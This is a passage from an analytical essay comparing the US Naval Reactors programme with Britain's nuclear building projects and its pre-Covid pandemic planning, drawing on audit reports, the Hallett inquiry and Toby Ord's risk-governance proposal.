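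Naval Reactors had six directors between February 1982 and January 2024, who served an average of seven years each. John Richardson served the shortest term, leaving after less than three years to become head of the navy. The other five retired from the navy when they left the job. An official who expects no further post has less reason to please others than NISA's rotating officials had.

Even a director who serves eight years has only about an 8% chance of seeing a disaster with a yearly risk of 1%, but the long term makes directors more likely to face the consequences of their decisions. An attack submarine takes six years or more to build, so a director may well still be in charge when a reactor he approved in his first year goes to sea.

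Under *50 USC 2406*, the director is also a deputy administrator of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that makes warheads, and has direct access to the Energy Secretary. His Energy Department role covers the laboratories that design and test reactors, and his navy role covers ships and crews. An admiral who wants a ship back at sea cannot simply order the director to approve its return, because part of the director's authority comes from the Energy Department.

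Naval Reactors buys reactors, promotes their use and also polices their safety, since the civilian Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not license warships. By the Fukushima inquiry's reasoning, this arrangement should be dangerous. One protection is that the navy would suffer directly from an accident, because its crews sleep near the reactor and a serious leak could close foreign ports to the whole nuclear fleet. But TEPCO also had a great deal to lose, and that did not prevent the Fukushima accident. If Naval Reactors has done better, its staff's expertise probably explains much of the difference.

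### Interviews, and engineers who can refuse

Rickover personally interviewed every officer who wanted to join the programme, about 14,000 by the usual count. He kept a chair with shortened front legs so that candidates slid forward while he questioned them. His successors have kept the final interview but not the chair. Naval Reactors' own engineers first set each candidate problems in calculus and physics and watch the candidate work through them. The director then sees the candidate for a few minutes and decides whether to accept them.

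These examiners know the field and can check an answer on the spot, unlike a typical Whitehall panel. But there seems to be no published comparison of the candidates the directors accepted with those they rejected, so it is hard to know whether the interviews identify good reactor operators or just good physics students.

Officers admitted to the US Navy's nuclear program spend about six months in a classroom and another six on a working reactor. They must later pass an engineer's examination before they can run a ship's reactor department. Every American submarine captain has completed this process and therefore knows the reactor plant. In the Royal Navy, warfare officers command submarines and engineer officers run the reactors. This gives captains more time to learn tactics, but it also means that deep knowledge of reactors does not lead to command.

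Naval Reactors also employs several hundred engineers at its headquarters. Contractors need their approval for technical decisions, and its representatives in shipyards and laboratories report straight to the director. *Nuclear Navy* (1974), a history by Richard Hewlett and Francis Duncan, gives an early example of this control. In September 1954 a small steam pipe burst on *Nautilus* during dockside tests. The shipyard had fitted welded tube meant for handrails instead of seamless pipe, and could not tell from its records where else it had done so. Rickover made the yard replace all the steam pipe of that size. He also overruled General Electric, which had developed a reactor cooled by liquid sodium for the submarine *Seawolf*. After leaks in the steam plant, he gave up on sodium and had the reactor replaced with a water-cooled one.

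An intelligent customer can recognise bad work, and Naval Reactors can also stop it. That power also let Rickover shut out designs he disliked. Norman Polmar and Thomas Allen, in their 1982 biography *Rickover*, blame him for holding back alternatives to his preferred kind of submarine. A director with poor judgment would hold the same power for an eight-year term.

### A clean record and some forged ones

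In 2006 the American government wrote a fact sheet for Japan, where it wanted to base a nuclear carrier. It said that its naval reactors had operated for over 5,700 reactor-years (one reactor in service for one year is one reactor-year) with no reactor accident and no release of radioactivity that had harmed human health or marine life. The total must have passed 7,000 since.

The measure counts a leak only if it does harm, so it excludes the traces of radioactivity that the submarine *Houston* leaked for up to two years before the navy noticed in 2008. It also covers only reactors, so it excludes the losses of *Thresher* in 1963 and *Scorpion* in 1968, which together had 228 people on board. *Thresher*'s reactor probably shut itself down after seawater burst in, and the crew could not restart it quickly enough to drive the boat to the surface. Rickover's organisation afterwards changed the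 procedure to allow a faster restart.

Naval Reactors' accident record is good, but it cannot prove on its own that the programme is safer than an average power company. Civilian power stations have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and five of their reactors melted down at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or about one for every 4,000 reactor-years. A navy whose reactors melted down at that rate would have had about a one-in-four chance of getting through 5,700 reactor-years without one. Inspections are more informative. In 1991 the General Accounting Office, which audits for Congress, examined the programme's laboratories and sites and found no significant deficiencies, after years of finding many elsewhere in the Energy Department. However, that inspection took place thirty-five years ago and covered only installations on land.

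The navy's own investigations, however, have found forged records and cheating. In 2007 the navy found that sailors on the submarine *Hampton* had skipped the daily checks of the reactor's water chemistry for about a month and then forged the log. An inspection caught them, and the captain lost his command. In 2010 the captain of *Memphis* also lost his command after members of his crew cheated in training examinations. A bigger case emerged in 2014 at the reactor training site near Charleston, South Carolina, where sailors had been sharing the answers to a qualification test. The navy expelled at least 34 of them and said that the cheating had gone on for at least seven years. It learned of the cheating when a sailor who was offered the answers reported it.

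None of this damaged a reactor, but it weakens the claim that technical selection and training produce honest records. Log entries and examination marks are the kind of countable output that Holmström and Milgrom warned about. The *Hampton* forgeries lasted weeks because inspectors checked the plant's records independently, while the cheating lasted years, perhaps because nobody was checking the examination in the same way.

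### Three building projects in Britain

Much of what the public knows about the management of Britain's nuclear weapons comes from the auditors who check government spending for Parliament. The National Audit Office's *Managing infrastructure projects on nuclear-regulated sites* (2020) traces three projects from their first budgets to late 2019:

| Project | Purpose | First forecast | 2019 forecast | Delay |
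|---|---|---|---|---|
| MENSA, at Burghfield | Assembling and dismantling warheads | £734 million | £1,806 million | 6.3 years |
| Core production capability, at Raynesway | Making reactor cores | £328 million | £474 million, excluding construction of the second building | 5.1 years |
| Primary build facility, at Barrow | Building submarines in large sections | £111 million | £240 million | 1.7 years |

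Together, the projects had gone £1.35 billion over their original budgets, an increase of 115%. The auditors attributed £647 million of that, nearly half, to starting construction too early. At Raynesway, Rolls-Royce's site in Derby, work on a reactor core factory began before the Ministry of Defence had settled the core's design, and the building turned out to be too small.

Contracts made the overruns worse. The ministry had not arranged for its main suppliers to share the cost of mistakes, and those suppliers mostly paid their own subcontractors on a cost-plus basis, so the taxpayer bore the increases. AWE, the company that ran the warhead sites, earned extra fees when work slipped into a later year, which happened partly because the ministry needed to save money in the current one. The auditors found that neither the ministry nor AWE watched the MENSA contracts closely enough, partly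 for lack of commercial expertise, and that the ministry was slow to notice that the design was immature and a subcontractor was doing badly.

The division of responsibility in Britain also made it harder to control costs. Site operators write safety cases thousands of pages long, and the regulator decides whether they meet the standard. Neither has a legal duty to keep the price down. The ministry pays, but on the licensed sites it has no formal part in the regulatory decision, and for years it held no regular discussions with the other two about cheaper designs. Independent reviewers found that the designers at Barrow had specified more than they needed to. In the American reactor programme, one organisation sets the safety standard and manages the budget. This makes the trade-off between safety and cost easier to see, but it leaves nobody outside the organisation to object if it gets the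 balance wrong.

The most damaging finding was that the ministry had no reliable way of passing on what it learned. In its previous round of nuclear building, in the 1980s and 1990s, it had started too early, signed bad contracts and failed to talk to regulators. The National Audit Office found extensive reviews of earlier projects but no example of the ministry formally recording the lessons and passing them on. If officials move every few years and nobody writes the lessons down, each generation has to learn them again from its own mistakes.

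The Public Accounts Committee repeated the cost forecasts in a follow-up report, published by UK Parliament in May 2020, and its chair, Meg Hillier, said the ministry had utterly failed to learn over decades. The auditors were somewhat less critical of recent years. In 2016 the ministry set up a Defence Nuclear Organisation to oversee the whole enterprise and renegotiated its contract with AWE, which moved 85% of its own supply chain to fixed or target prices. The government took AWE back into public ownership in 2021.

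### Dreadnought and the newest ratings

All three projects support the four submarines that carry Britain's nuclear missiles, or their replacements, the Dreadnought class. When the government proposed the new submarines in 2006, it expected the first in about 2024. In 2010 ministers delayed it to 2028, chiefly to save money in the short term, and in 2015 they delayed it again to the early 2030s. BAE Systems' *Major contract funds new nuclear deterrent submarines* (2026) still gives the early 2030s, so the present fleet has to stay in service until then.

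The Dreadnought programme has a budget of £31 billion and a further £10 billion for contingencies. In *UK commits further £6bn to Dreadnought, the unaffordable deterrent*, the trade journalist Thomas (2026) reports that the ministry had spent £17.4 billion by March 2024 and had drawn £3.37 billion from the contingency. Drawing on the contingency is not yet an overrun, though the programme may still exceed its budget, as Thomas is certain it will. The delay of several years since 2006 was largely the choice of ministers, so it is poor evidence against the project's managers.

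The National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority (NISTA) monitors the British government's largest projects. Once a year it publishes a colour rating for most of them, showing how likely each is to meet its objectives on time and within budget. NISTA (2026) reports that of the 189 projects on its list in March 2026, 29 were green, 109 amber and 34 red, while 17 were exempt from publication. Dreadnought is one of three that the government calls "mega projects". The defence ministry's ratings were worse than average a year earlier. The National Audit Office (2025) counted 12 red, 27 amber and three green among the ministry's 47 projects, which leaves five without a colour. The reactor-core project at Raynesway was red in the March 2024 data, which officially meant that success appeared unachievable.

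The senior responsible owner supplies the project's colour rating unless NISTA has reviewed or supported the project within the previous six months. An owner can therefore stay amber for a while by hiding trouble, while one who admits it goes red and gets expert help. NISTA insists that red does not mean failure, but if promotion panels counted red ratings against candidates, owners would learn to report amber.

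### Who led, and where they went next

The British enterprise's leaders have mostly come from outside it. Julian Kelly, who headed the Defence Nuclear Organisation from 2017, had been in charge of public spending at the Treasury. He left after about two years to become chief financial officer of the health service in England. Vanessa Nicholls followed him. Her successor in 2022 was Madelaine McTernan, a former banker who came from the Vaccine Taskforce, the unit that bought Britain's Covid vaccines. Neither Kelly nor McTernan had made a career in reactors or weapons, and neither could have run Naval Reactors under the American order.

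The ministry could reasonably look for somebody who understood contracts, because the head of the British enterprise negotiates with monopoly suppliers and the Treasury, and the auditors had complained of too little commercial skill. Engineers and naval officers work lower down, many of them in the Submarine Delivery Agency, which buys and maintains the boats. But a head cannot judge from a knowledge of contracts whether a reactor core design is settled enough to build a factory around, and two years is hardly enough time to find out which staff can.

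The agency's chief executives had more closely related experience. Ian Booth, who ran it from its launch in 2018, had led the alliance of firms that built the navy's two aircraft carriers. Vice-Admiral Chris Gardner, who succeeded him in 2022, had run ship purchasing for the ministry. Booth is the clearest case of someone who had a record of delivering projects before being appointed to a nuclear post. The carriers went far over their original budget, but much of the increase followed from ministers' decisions to slow construction and to change the aircraft the ships would carry. To judge his record, whoever appointed him would have needed to know how much of the overrun he was responsible for.

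Stephen Lovegrove's promotion is just as hard to interpret. He became the ministry's permanent secretary in 2016 and so answered to Parliament for its spending. In January 2020 the auditors concluded that the early management of the three building projects had not given value for money. In 2021 he became National Security Adviser. MENSA and the core factory had started in 2011 and 2012, under other people, and the same auditors credited the ministry with improvements after 2016. Cummings might take the promotion as proof that failure does no harm to a career, but it could equally have been a reward for those improvements.

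Below this level the records are more systematic. NISTA's *Major projects data* explains that departments publish lists of senior responsible owners with their letters of appointment, so readers can compare successive lists to work out how long each owner stayed. Military projects on the 2026 list will take 20.3 years on average. If each owner stays three years, as officers in the armed forces often do, a project of that length will have about seven owners.

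Such lists could not show whether a bad project harmed its owner's later career, because they give names and dates but not the decisions that each owner made or inherited. Difficult projects may also go to the most capable people, who would then look worse than colleagues with easier ones. The defence list also has gaps. In *Ministry of Defence*, the minister Luke Pollard (2025) told an MP that the ministry discloses declassified performance information for "most" of its major programmes. The public record can therefore show that people were promoted or left after a project went well or badly, but not that the project was the reason.

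### Cummings's claims and the audited record

Cummings told Patel that he spent a lot of 2020 in bunkers without phones, hearing officials describe the state of the nuclear enterprise. He concluded that it was "absolutely horrific". He said successive administrations had put off hard problems and parts of the infrastructure did not work properly. By his account, tens of billions of pounds of future spending were also missing from the official accounts, and safety had been neglected for years.

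The claim about infrastructure is well supported. The auditors describe warhead and reactor sites dating from the 1950s and 1960s, many of which were reaching the end of their lives at the same time. After MENSA was delayed, the ministry expected to spend £21 million on upgrades to keep the old warhead facility within the rules. More recently, the docks have become the worst problem. In June 2026 all five available Astute-class attack submarines were in port awaiting maintenance or repair, according to nuclear-news' *UK Navy nuclear submarine fleet stuck in dock while awaiting maintenance* (2026), which summarises a *Telegraph* article. But little about the infrastructure's condition was secret in 2020, because the auditors published their findings that January, before most of his meetings.

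What he says about money has more support than one might expect. In December 2023, a few weeks after the interview appeared, the National Audit Office reported that the ministry's ten-year forecast for nuclear work had risen by £38.2 billion, or 62%, in a single year. Some of the increase came from new work, including a submarine that Britain is designing with Australia and the United States, and some came from inflation, so it does not measure what officials had been hiding in 2020. Still, a rise of that size suggests that the earlier accounts were incomplete.

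A department can mislead Parliament by tens of billions of pounds without keeping anything secret, simply because it doesn't know its own costs. In June 2025 the ministry thought that its commitments across all of defence exceeded its budget by £1.4 billion. By November, after its staff had added up the costs in detail, the gap was £28.8 billion, according to the National Audit Office's *£298bn defence plan lays foundations for SDR delivery, but cost pressures remain*. The ministry apparently hadn't concealed the larger figure in June, because nobody had worked it out yet.

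Britain's spending on defence nuclear work is growing. It was £10.9 billion in 2024–25, or 18% of the defence budget, and may reach 25%, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Drift at the MoD*. In April 2026 an MP asked for the yearly cost as a share of national income. Pollard (2026), in *Defence Nuclear Enterprise*, gave no figure and replied that a forthcoming plan would consider the matter. Janes reported that the plan, published in June, included £63 billion over four years for the deterrent and submarines. That averages nearly £16 billion a year, an increase from 2024–25 if the two totals cover the same work.

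Cummings's claim about safety is much harder to judge. The National Audit Office noted in 2020 that regulators had always found the sites safe to operate, but that the civilian regulator was keeping some of them under closer supervision because of significant past shortcomings. This is consistent with a good deal of neglect, but also with a regulator doing its job. Outsiders cannot see the condition of the warheads or the detailed safety evidence, and Cummings cannot lawfully publish what he heard, so nobody without a clearance can judge whether "appalling" is fair.

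Some problems in Britain's nuclear submarine programme have become public only months or years later, so an absence of reported problems does not necessarily mean there are none. In January 2012 instruments detected low levels of radioactivity in the cooling water of the navy's test reactor at Dounreay, in Scotland. The ministry told the Scottish environmental regulator that September and asked it to restrict the information to those who needed it. The government told Parliament in March 2014, when it also announced that it would refuel the submarine *Vanguard* as a precaution. That decision later added to the cost and delay of the core project at Raynesway. In June 2016 a Trident missile failed in a test. MPs voted to renew the submarines the next month without having heard about the failure, which became public only when a newspaper reported it in 2017.

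Those episodes support Cummings's argument that classification shields bad news, but the building projects suggest the argument has a limit. Auditors reported publicly on problems with the nuclear docks at Devonport as early as 2002, and the ministry later made similar mistakes at Burghfield. Publishing such reports evidently does little good if no official's career depends on having read them.

In June 2026 the government accepted part of the case and agreed to set up a committee of MPs to examine nuclear spending, including audit reports too sensitive for the usual channels. The Cabinet Office's *Parliamentary scrutiny of the Defence Nuclear Enterprise* (2026) states that the Prime Minister will appoint its members. A ministerial answer dated 20 October on Beyond the Vote's *The Westminster lens* suggests that the committee did not yet exist. It could check the hidden costs. Whether it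 will also ask who ran a failing project and where they went afterwards depends on its remit, which ministers describe as "tightly focused".

### How far the comparison holds

Naval Reactors has a narrower job than the British enterprise. It is responsible for reactors but does not make warheads or run shipyards, and its budget from the Energy Department is about $2 billion a year. The British enterprise is also responsible for warheads, submarines and bases, so comparing the American record on reactors with the record of a British warhead factory is unfair to Britain.

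It is fairer to compare MENSA or the Raynesway factory with American nuclear building projects, which have also gone badly. In 2012, designers of a new uranium plant at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee discovered that the equipment would not fit unless they raised the roof by 13 feet. The redesign cost about half a billion dollars. That project belonged to the National Nuclear Security Administration, where the director of Naval Reactors has his second job. Naval Reactors' own new building for spent fuel in Idaho has also run late and over budget, so long tenure and deep knowledge of reactors evidently do not make an organisation good at construction.

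They have not fixed American submarine building either. In April 2024 a navy review found that the first of the new Columbia-class missile submarines was running 12 to 16 months late and one group of attack submarines about three years late, largely because skilled workers were scarce and parts arrived late. The yards were completing about 1.2 attack submarines a year against a target of two. Repairs were also delayed. *Boise* returned from a deployment in 2015, lost its permission to dive in 2017 and was still waiting for a full overhaul at the start of 2024. Other parts of the navy manage the yards, so Naval Reactors is not directly responsible for these failures, but they show that a well-run reactor programme can exist within a badly delayed submarine programme.

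The US Navy plans to build a nuclear-powered battleship, which would add work for the same suppliers. Navy Lookout's *US Navy’s nuclear battleship plan raises questions for carriers, submarines and AUKUS* (2026) warns that the reactor vendor, dockyards and specialist workers the ship would need are already at their limit. The director of Naval Reactors' authority to reject a bad reactor does not let him increase the supply of welders.

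The American programme is also much larger than the British one. The American navy has about 80 nuclear-powered ships and a fairly steady flow of orders, enough to occupy several hundred headquarters engineers and whole laboratories with reactor work. Britain has about ten nuclear submarines and builds new facilities in bursts a generation apart. The auditors noted that these peaks and troughs make it hard to keep skilled people. A small country may be unable to copy Naval Reactors' staff at a reasonable price, however it structures careers.

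Britain's own history provides a fairer test of in-house expertise than a count of American reactor-years, because it compares different periods in the same country. In the 1990s the ministry cut its technical staff and handed responsibility for designing the Astute submarines to its contractor, which had little experience of the work. The first boat was delivered years late. *Learning from Experience* (2011), a RAND Corporation study by John Schank and colleagues, attributes much of the trouble to the loss of expertise at both the ministry and the contractor after a long gap in submarine orders. From 2003, engineers from Electric Boat, the American yard that built *Nautilus*, helped to rescue the project. The gap in orders coincided with the new contracting method, so the case cannot separate their effects.

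The eight-year term is the easiest part of the American system to copy, because it needs neither a large fleet nor a big budget. Britain could appoint the head of its enterprise, and the owner of each of its largest projects, to serve until a named milestone such as the first submarine's sea trials. Pay would have to rise within the post, or people would keep leaving for other jobs. The ministry would also have to find candidates who know enough about the technology to justify an eight-year appointment, since a long term protects poor appointees as much as good ones.

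## British pandemic planning before Covid-19

Britain's nuclear enterprise has a head, although holders of the post soon move on. Before 2020, nobody in Whitehall had the equivalent job for pandemics. Many people in Britain and abroad nevertheless believed that the country was among the best prepared in the world. By June 2023, it had recorded more than 225,000 deaths involving Covid-19. Heather Hallett, a former Court of Appeal judge, chairs the public inquiry into what went wrong. Its *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) examined the years of preparation and drew on evidence from 68 witnesses, including many of the senior officials responsible.

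### Who owned the risk

Whitehall assigns each kind of emergency to a lead department, which prepares for it and manages the response. The transport department is responsible for rail accidents and the environment department for floods. The Department of Health and Social Care was responsible for pandemics. It could write plans for hospitals, but it could not order the Home Office to set up health checks at the border or tell the Treasury how to support closed businesses.

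A small Cabinet Office unit, the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, coordinated departments' plans and ran COBR, the committee in which ministers manage crises. Katharine Hammond, its director from August 2016 to August 2020, told the inquiry that it was not in charge of other departments' preparations. The unit also compiled a classified assessment of the risks facing the country, and from 2008 it published a version of it as the National Risk Register. Ministers discussed such risks in a subcommittee of the National Security Council, which last met in February 2017. The government formally abolished the subcommittee in July 2019, so when the virus arrived six months later, no group of ministers was overseeing preparations across departments.

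Public Health England, an agency of the health department, watched for outbreaks, traced contacts and looked after the influenza stockpiles. Duncan Selbie, who ran it from 2012 to August 2020, testified that it was well prepared for the emergency work the department had commissioned, which never included mass testing.

Hallett lists nine scientific groups with some responsibility for infectious disease, including one on new respiratory viruses, one on dangerous pathogens and one that modelled influenza. The health department sponsored most of them, and they generally reported to its officials. The department responsible for the risk therefore strongly influenced what scientists examined. Even so, Chris Whitty, the Chief Medical Officer for England, told the inquiry that other countries considered the British system of scientific advice among the stronger ones.

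### Why the plans were for influenza

When Matt Hancock became Health Secretary in July 2018, Clara Swinson, one of his most senior officials, sent him a note describing pandemic influenza as the government's highest risk. She put the chance of a pandemic at 3% a year and the deaths in a "reasonable worst case" at 750,000.

Officials based the 3% on the three influenza pandemics of the twentieth century, which killed roughly 228,000, 5,000 and 37,500 people in Britain. That figure was the chance of any influenza pandemic, and most would be far less severe than the worst case.

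The national risk assessment contained only one other scenario for human infectious disease, an outbreak of a new disease. The 2019 edition estimated that influenza could kill 820,000 people and the new disease 200. The estimate of 200 was based on SARS, a coronavirus that spread from China in 2002 and 2003 and barely reached Britain. In 2013 the committee on dangerous pathogens had advised that a new outbreak was likely, but that nobody could yet estimate its size. The health department nevertheless used SARS as its only model, which Hallett calls a significant error. Planners who relied on the assessment would have concluded that a new disease called for a few specialist beds, and England commissioned eight for airborne infections of this kind.

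Britain's plan for anything larger was a 2011 influenza strategy, which officials believed they could adapt to other viruses. Planners assumed that nobody could stop a new virus from spreading, so they prepared to cope with as many as 315,000 additional deaths in fifteen weeks. Hancock told the inquiry that this doctrine was a bigger mistake than planning for the wrong virus, though he had been responsible for the strategy for eighteen months before Covid. Whitty said he half agreed. He thought planners had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic but were right to have a plan for when everything else failed.

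Between 2008 and 2019, the risk assessments repeatedly referred to a national plan for SARS. Hallett asked the government for the plan, received only interim plans that two health agencies had written for their own use, and was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed.

The planners have a reasonable defence. Influenza was, and remains, the largest predictable threat from disease, and experts across the Western world agreed. The Independent reported that David Cameron, Prime Minister from 2010 to 2016, told the inquiry he kept coming back to how much time had been spent on flu, but added that it really was a big danger. Hammond said that her unit lacked the staff to work through several pandemic scenarios. Other witnesses called Covid a "black swan", an event nobody could have foreseen.

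Hallett rejected that last argument because SARS and then MERS, a deadlier coronavirus identified in 2012, had made another coronavirus outbreak foreseeable. Nobody could have predicted this particular virus, but planners could still have seen that 200 deaths was a poor upper limit for every unknown disease. Sally Davies, Whitty's predecessor, testified that she asked in about 2015 whether Britain should prepare for SARS, and that experts assured her it would die out before many cases reached the country.

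### What the exercises taught

The government rehearsed for epidemics many times. Three of its exercises are enough to show the pattern:

| Exercise | Scenario | Main lessons | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipshape, June 2003 | SARS | Contact tracing, quarantine, protective equipment, spare hospital capacity, care homes | Most of these subjects came up again in 2016 |
| Alice, February 2016 | 50 confirmed MERS cases and 650 possible contacts | 12 actions, including a plan to expand testing and a study of quarantine | Nobody took responsibility for the actions, and some remained unfinished |
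| Cygnus, October 2016 | Influenza affecting up to half the population | 22 detailed lessons | 14 unfinished in June 2020 |

Cygnus involved more than 950 people over three days. Its organisers concluded that Britain's plans and capability were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. In February 2017, ministers met to discuss the exercise, but that conclusion does not appear in the record of their meeting. They agreed that officials should study more radical ways to slow transmission and consider whether non-essential workers should stay at home. Officials then set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board but left both ideas out of its work plan.

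The board finished some useful work, including a draft emergency law and better arrangements for handling large numbers of deaths. Plans for extra capacity in hospitals and social care remained incomplete. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, and its next meeting after that was on 23 January 2020.

Few people outside central government could press for faster progress. Only eight of the 42 local resilience forums, which bring together councils, police and health services, took part in Cygnus. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained the exercise's report only after another body went to court in 2020. It did not learn of Alice until 2022.

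### Staff, money and structure

Hallett gave several reasons why so little happened, and they call for different remedies. One was a shortage of staff. In August 2017 Hammond warned that the health department had not committed enough resources to the readiness programme. From late 2018, Operation Yellowhammer, the preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal, took many of the people who remained. The Secretariat paused everything except Yellowhammer and a few essential activities. Oliver Dowden, then a Cabinet Office minister, argued that Yellowhammer had left Britain "match fit" for Covid because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff it could redeploy. Hallett accepted that Yellowhammer had brought some benefits, such as larger stocks of medicines, but concluded that the board would have missed its deadlines anyway.

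She also blames rapid changes of personnel for the loss of institutional memory. Civil Service World highlighted this finding and her view that groupthink was a "systemic flaw". However, turnover is a poor explanation at the top of the system. Hammond took over the Secretariat two months before Cygnus and stayed until August 2020. Throughout that period, Christopher Wormald was the health department's permanent secretary and Selbie was at Public Health England. Swinson arrived the month after the exercise, and Jeremy Hunt was Health Secretary for nearly six years. Turnover lower down may have done more harm, but the people best placed to insist on the Cygnus lessons were in post when the organisers wrote them.

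Lack of expertise better explains some of the gaps. Emma Reed, who ran emergency preparedness at the health department from February 2018, told the inquiry that nobody had discussed quarantine or contact tracing with her. Ministers often had no training in emergencies, and Hallett found that they did not challenge their advisers enough. Local directors of public health, who had relevant training, were not routinely members of the resilience forums.

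Other failures were due to a lack of money. The National Health Service ran at full capacity every winter, was short of staff and had many hospital buildings that were not fit for purpose. A larger planning team could not have changed that. Laboratories that could expand to test a whole population would also have cost a great deal, although Hallett thinks the expense would plainly have been worthwhile. But a lack of money does not explain why nobody wrote the briefing paper on South Korea that participants in Exercise Alice had asked for. South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people to contain MERS in 2015, and one competent official would probably have needed only a few weeks to describe how. The health department began studying quarantine in East Asia but paused the work to save staff time.

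Splitting the planning between separate programmes made these problems harder to notice. One programme used contact tracing and isolation for a handful of patients with rare, dangerous infections. Another dealt with influenza, for which planners expected millions of cases. Nobody was responsible for checking whether contact tracing and isolation could work on that scale. Michael Gove, a Cabinet Office minister in 2020, told the inquiry that the government had asked too much of the health department early in the crisis, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*.

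In December 2024, five months after Hallett published her findings, Wormald became Cabinet Secretary, the post that Romeo now holds. This fits Cummings's claim that failure does not harm officials' careers, but it is weak evidence, because Hallett criticised the department rather than Wormald personally, and he was responsible for much besides pandemics in his eight years there. Ministers did abolish Public Health England, although the department had set its remit, and gave its work on infectious disease to a new agency.

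### How SAGE brings in outside experts

The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) meets only during emergencies. It advised on swine flu in 2009 and on the Fukushima accident in 2011, when ministers needed to know whether Britons in Tokyo were safe. The Government Chief Scientific Adviser convenes and chairs it, jointly with the Chief Medical Officer if the emergency is medical. The chairs and a secretariat from the Government Office for Science choose whom to invite, and the list can change from one meeting to the next. Most of the outside experts are academics who keep their university posts. Specialist groups on modelling and behaviour do much of the detailed work.

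Ministers and officials, usually through COBR or the Cabinet Office, give SAGE its main questions, and the chairs help to word them. SAGE members can raise other matters but do not decide policy. SAGE first met about Covid on 22 January 2020 and met more than a hundred times during the pandemic.

This arrangement can put some of the country's best scientists to work for the government within days, without assigning them a civil service grade. It also gives two senior advisers considerable influence over which disciplines are represented. The government did not publish a list of participants until May 2020, after *The Guardian* reported that Cummings was attending meetings. Because SAGE starts work only once an emergency begins, its members were not in a position to notice in 2017 that the readiness board had no plan for quarantine.

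In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's second report, published in November 2025, Hallett credited SAGE with providing high-quality advice at great speed, but found that ministers had limited its usefulness by failing to set clear objectives. Modellers can estimate how many people would die under different policies, but ministers must decide how much school closure is justified to prevent those deaths. Hallett recommended that the Government Office for Science keep an up-to-date register of experts willing to serve, which would widen the choice of people but not clarify ministers' objectives. She also called for future pandemic strategies to set out how governments will take decisions.

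### A biosecurity meeting in 2020

Cummings told Patel about a smaller experiment with outside advice, at a meeting on biosecurity he organised with officials in the summer of 2020. Biosecurity here meant protection against dangerous biological work as well as natural disease. Cummings brought a young scientist, whom he calls only James, without explaining who he was. The officials assured Cummings that certain developments were impossible, or science fiction, or ten years away. When Cummings turned to him at the end, James said he had done nearly all of it himself in the laboratory in the previous two or three years.

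This account comes from one participant, Cummings, who gave it three years later and had a long-standing quarrel with the civil service. He called the meeting and chose the scientist, and he does not identify the officials or the work. Minutes, or an account from James or one of the officials, could settle what was said. Hallett's finding that ministers heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion makes the story more plausible but does not confirm it, because she was examining preparations for natural outbreaks.

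Even if Cummings remembers the exchange correctly, the two sides may have been answering different questions. A trained scientist in a well-equipped laboratory can do many things that an attacker could not, and the officials may have meant that no attacker was close. Cummings himself said that the episode did not show the whole biosecurity system to be a disaster. It does suggest that a single practising scientist can test an official forecast with little effort. Officials could arrange such tests themselves, without taking anyone by surprise.

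### Ord's three lines of defence

During the pandemic, Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave a House of Lords committee a plan for making such checks permanent. *Three lines of defence* uses a structure from company risk management, in which operating staff manage risks, a central office supervises them and independent auditors check both.

Ord's first line would consist of eight risk ownership units inside departments, each with two to six officials. One unit would cover biological security, another would cover artificial intelligence, and others would cover subjects such as the electricity grid and extreme climate change. The second line would be a new Deputy National Security Adviser for extreme risks, who would have a staff of ten and be accountable for the whole system. The third would be an institute of 13 people outside government, which would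 audit the work, advise the deputy and have the legal right to raise its own money. Ord wanted a deputy who cared more about extreme risks than about career progression, which is close to how Gailmard and Patty describe a zealot.

He priced the three lines at £4.12 million a year and asked for another £4.14 million for first projects. His case rested partly on an estimate that humanity faces a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe within a century. He described his figures as rough and personal, and the plan does not depend on them. If a £100 billion disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, the combined £8.26 million is worth spending if it reduces that chance to about 0.992%.

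Ord's staffing plans are less convincing than the structure he proposed. His artificial intelligence unit would have a head and two coordinators paid £52,075 each, with nobody employed mainly for technical work. The biological unit is better, with two of its six officials assigned to particular projects. His costings for these units include no technical allowance. Ord also said that philanthropists might contribute and that about 20 experts had expressed interest in working for the new bodies. That would have helped the institute to start quickly, but its staff and donors might have come from the same small research community, and auditors who all know one another can develop their own groupthink.

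### Hallett's proposals and the government's answers

Ord would have strengthened departments and put a supervisor above them, while Hallett wants the government to abolish the lead department model for emergencies that affect the whole country and have the Cabinet Office lead instead. She argues that only the centre has the authority to settle disputes between ministries. Ord's approach has the advantage that virologists and engineers are more likely to work in departments. A strong Cabinet Office unit would still need people who could judge whether a department's plan was good.

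They are closer on the use of outsiders to challenge plans. Hallett recommended that civil servants regularly use external "red teams" to attack a plan and look for gaps in it. These teams would include economists and social scientists as well as natural scientists, and would also examine the design of exercises. She proposed an independent body to give governments strategic advice on preparedness, consult local public health directors and voluntary groups, and make recommendations. Parliament would set it up by law, making it harder for ministers to close than the subcommittee they dropped in 2019. Like Ord's institute, it could not compel ministers to follow its advice.

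In December 2021 the Lords committee took up part of Ord's thinking and recommended an independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a government chief risk officer. The government did not create the office, and in 2022 it announced a head of resilience within the Cabinet Office instead. It never adopted Ord's eight units as a package. The closest match to his second line came in the 2023 Biological Security Strategy, which covers only biological risks and put a Cabinet Office minister and the Deputy National Security Adviser in charge of carrying it out.

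Ministers replied to Hallett's first report in January 2025, and she published an update on the responses on 17 January, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *About this module*. Ministers agreed that plans needed more outside challenge, which the red teams were meant to provide. They gave the Cabinet Office a larger role in the most serious emergencies but kept lead departments, and they did not commit to the statutory body. Hallett had set deadlines of July 2025 for a new committee of ministers and July 2026 for cutting the number of groups beneath it. Her inquiry is due to continue publishing reports until 2027.

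The most visible change so far is Exercise Pegasus, a national rehearsal in autumn 2025 based on a fictional enterovirus, a virus from a different family from influenza. Hallett recommended a published report within three months of any exercise and, within six months, an action plan that names who will carry out each step. Exercise Alice produced twelve actions but did not name who would carry them out.

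## The Vaccine Taskforce and emergency buying in 2020

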